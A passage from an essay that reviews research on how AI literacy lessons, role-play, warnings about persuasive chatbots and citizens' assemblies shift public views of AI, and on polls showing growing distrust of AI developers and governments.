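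Viewers of all the videos did become more confident in their opinions on that question, averaging 4.95 compared with 4.47 without a video. A short explanation can therefore make people more certain of what they already believed. Having to do the explaining themselves has roughly the opposite effect.

Acting as a language model seems to raise people's confidence too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played a language model going through its training, while 133 others had a different lesson. Afterwards, the role-players rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the others. *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests this might be because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. If so, the role-play itself made little difference to trust.

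Interactive tutorials had a smaller effect. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people's average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 after they used an interactive tutorial about language models. Ratings also rose significantly among people who got a static version. Both studies relied on self-ratings, which were only weakly related to test scores among the Taiwanese teachers, so it is hard to tell how much anyone learned.

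Schools are trying longer courses. Zhang and colleagues mention a two-day workshop for 25 elementary teachers in Taiwan, after which the teachers showed significant gains in their knowledge of AI, their ability to use it and their understanding of its ethics. Taiwan now requires AI lessons from middle school onward. These programs aim to build competence rather than to calm or alarm anyone, so they could succeed without changing how dangerous pupils think AI is.

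Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to measuring that. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages to read and questioned them before and after. They kept only the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of those texts described the systems in human terms, but this wording made little or no difference to readers' views.

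Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for each change, which measures how much better the results fit a real change than no change. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

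They also asked about control, including whether people might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The evidence was too weak to show whether readers had changed their minds about control, even after reading a frightening text. Few other experiments have included questions about turning AI off.

The result on safety testing needs some caution. The questions before and after reading were different, which could explain some of the change, and there was no comparison group for the frightening articles. Hou and colleagues compared the two neutral versions only with each other, so their results don't show whether reading an explanation of AI changes people's views compared with reading nothing.

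Teaching people about AI can be useful without changing their general opinion of it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that chatbots can be told to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning reduced the change in these participants' beliefs by about half (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), but had no significant effect on their trust in AI.

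### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies give people far more time than a survey experiment does. Organizers invite a varied group, provide information and access to experts, and let the members debate before making recommendations. On AI, organizers have mostly asked members what governments and companies should do, so the main results are policy preferences.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported some significant and substantial changes of opinion after a forum on AI that it ran with Meta in several countries. The Belgian Federal Government assembled a panel for three weekends in 2024 and recorded its members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after. Before-and-after questions can show that people changed their minds, but it is harder to tell why. Someone who spends three weekends on a panel learns facts, hears about other members' jobs and families, and may also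 adopt the group's views.

For this reason, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used control groups. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI. The control groups help separate the effect of the discussion from that of the month's news. However, the law covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots or agents, so the exercise is a poor guide to what people would think about rogue AI after a similar discussion.

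Other assemblies have also covered everyday uses. Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that members of a Scottish assembly wanted a legal guarantee of public benefit before any private company could use health service data. The report on the assembly also suggests that new commercial data centers set up trusts to benefit the communities around them. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center held a four-day assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, after surveying 734 residents.

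The Scottish proposal on data centers is a good example of what people may ask for when they have time to consider the matter. It doesn't dispute that the building uses local land, power and water. The demand is about fairness in who gains from the building, though knowing exactly how many liters the cooling consumes would help set the amount of money.

### When the worry is about the owners

Explaining how computing infrastructure works may not address people's worries about who controls it. Someone can know exactly how OpenAI would switch off ChatGPT and still doubt that it would do so in time.

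Polls show plenty of distrust, and it is growing. Quinnipiac University Poll has asked Americans twice whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent their interests:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| They do not | 37% | 47% |
| I don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

Over those 11 months, fewer people felt they knew too little to answer and more gave a negative answer, while the share giving a positive answer didn't change. These were different samples, so nobody can trace individual changes, but the figures don't support the idea that people will trust AI companies once they know more about AI.

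People don't trust governments much more. In its 2026 survey, YouGov asked whom people trusted to use technology responsibly. Of 14 options, politicians came last at 22% and foreign governments second to last at 28%, while 90% of people trusted themselves. Half of Republicans trusted the US government, compared with 29% of Democrats. With a Republican in the White House, that gap probably has more to do with who is in power than with how well people understand technology.

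Companies also have a commercial reason not to explain too much. Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses should aim AI products at people who know less about AI and emphasize how magical it seems. Customers therefore have some reason to suspect that a company prefers them not to understand its product.

Better knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to action either. In the internet-drawing study, technical people did no more than others to protect their privacy.

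Other evidence suggests that better understanding could change people's views. Distrust can lead people to wrong conclusions that facts could correct. The readers who dismissed the attack on Hugging Face as a marketing stunt were less worried because they distrusted OpenAI, but the order of events counted against their theory. The gun control experiment suggests that people will learn facts they don't like, and that learning them can change their views on policy. Many people also have not made up their minds, since nearly half of Americans told Quinnipiac that they didn't know enough to judge who leads AI development.

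I think the objection is right that explaining the machinery won't make people trust its owners, and there is no reason it should. But it can help people work out whom they need to trust, which is mainly the developer if the model is closed and everyone who runs a copy if it is open-weight.
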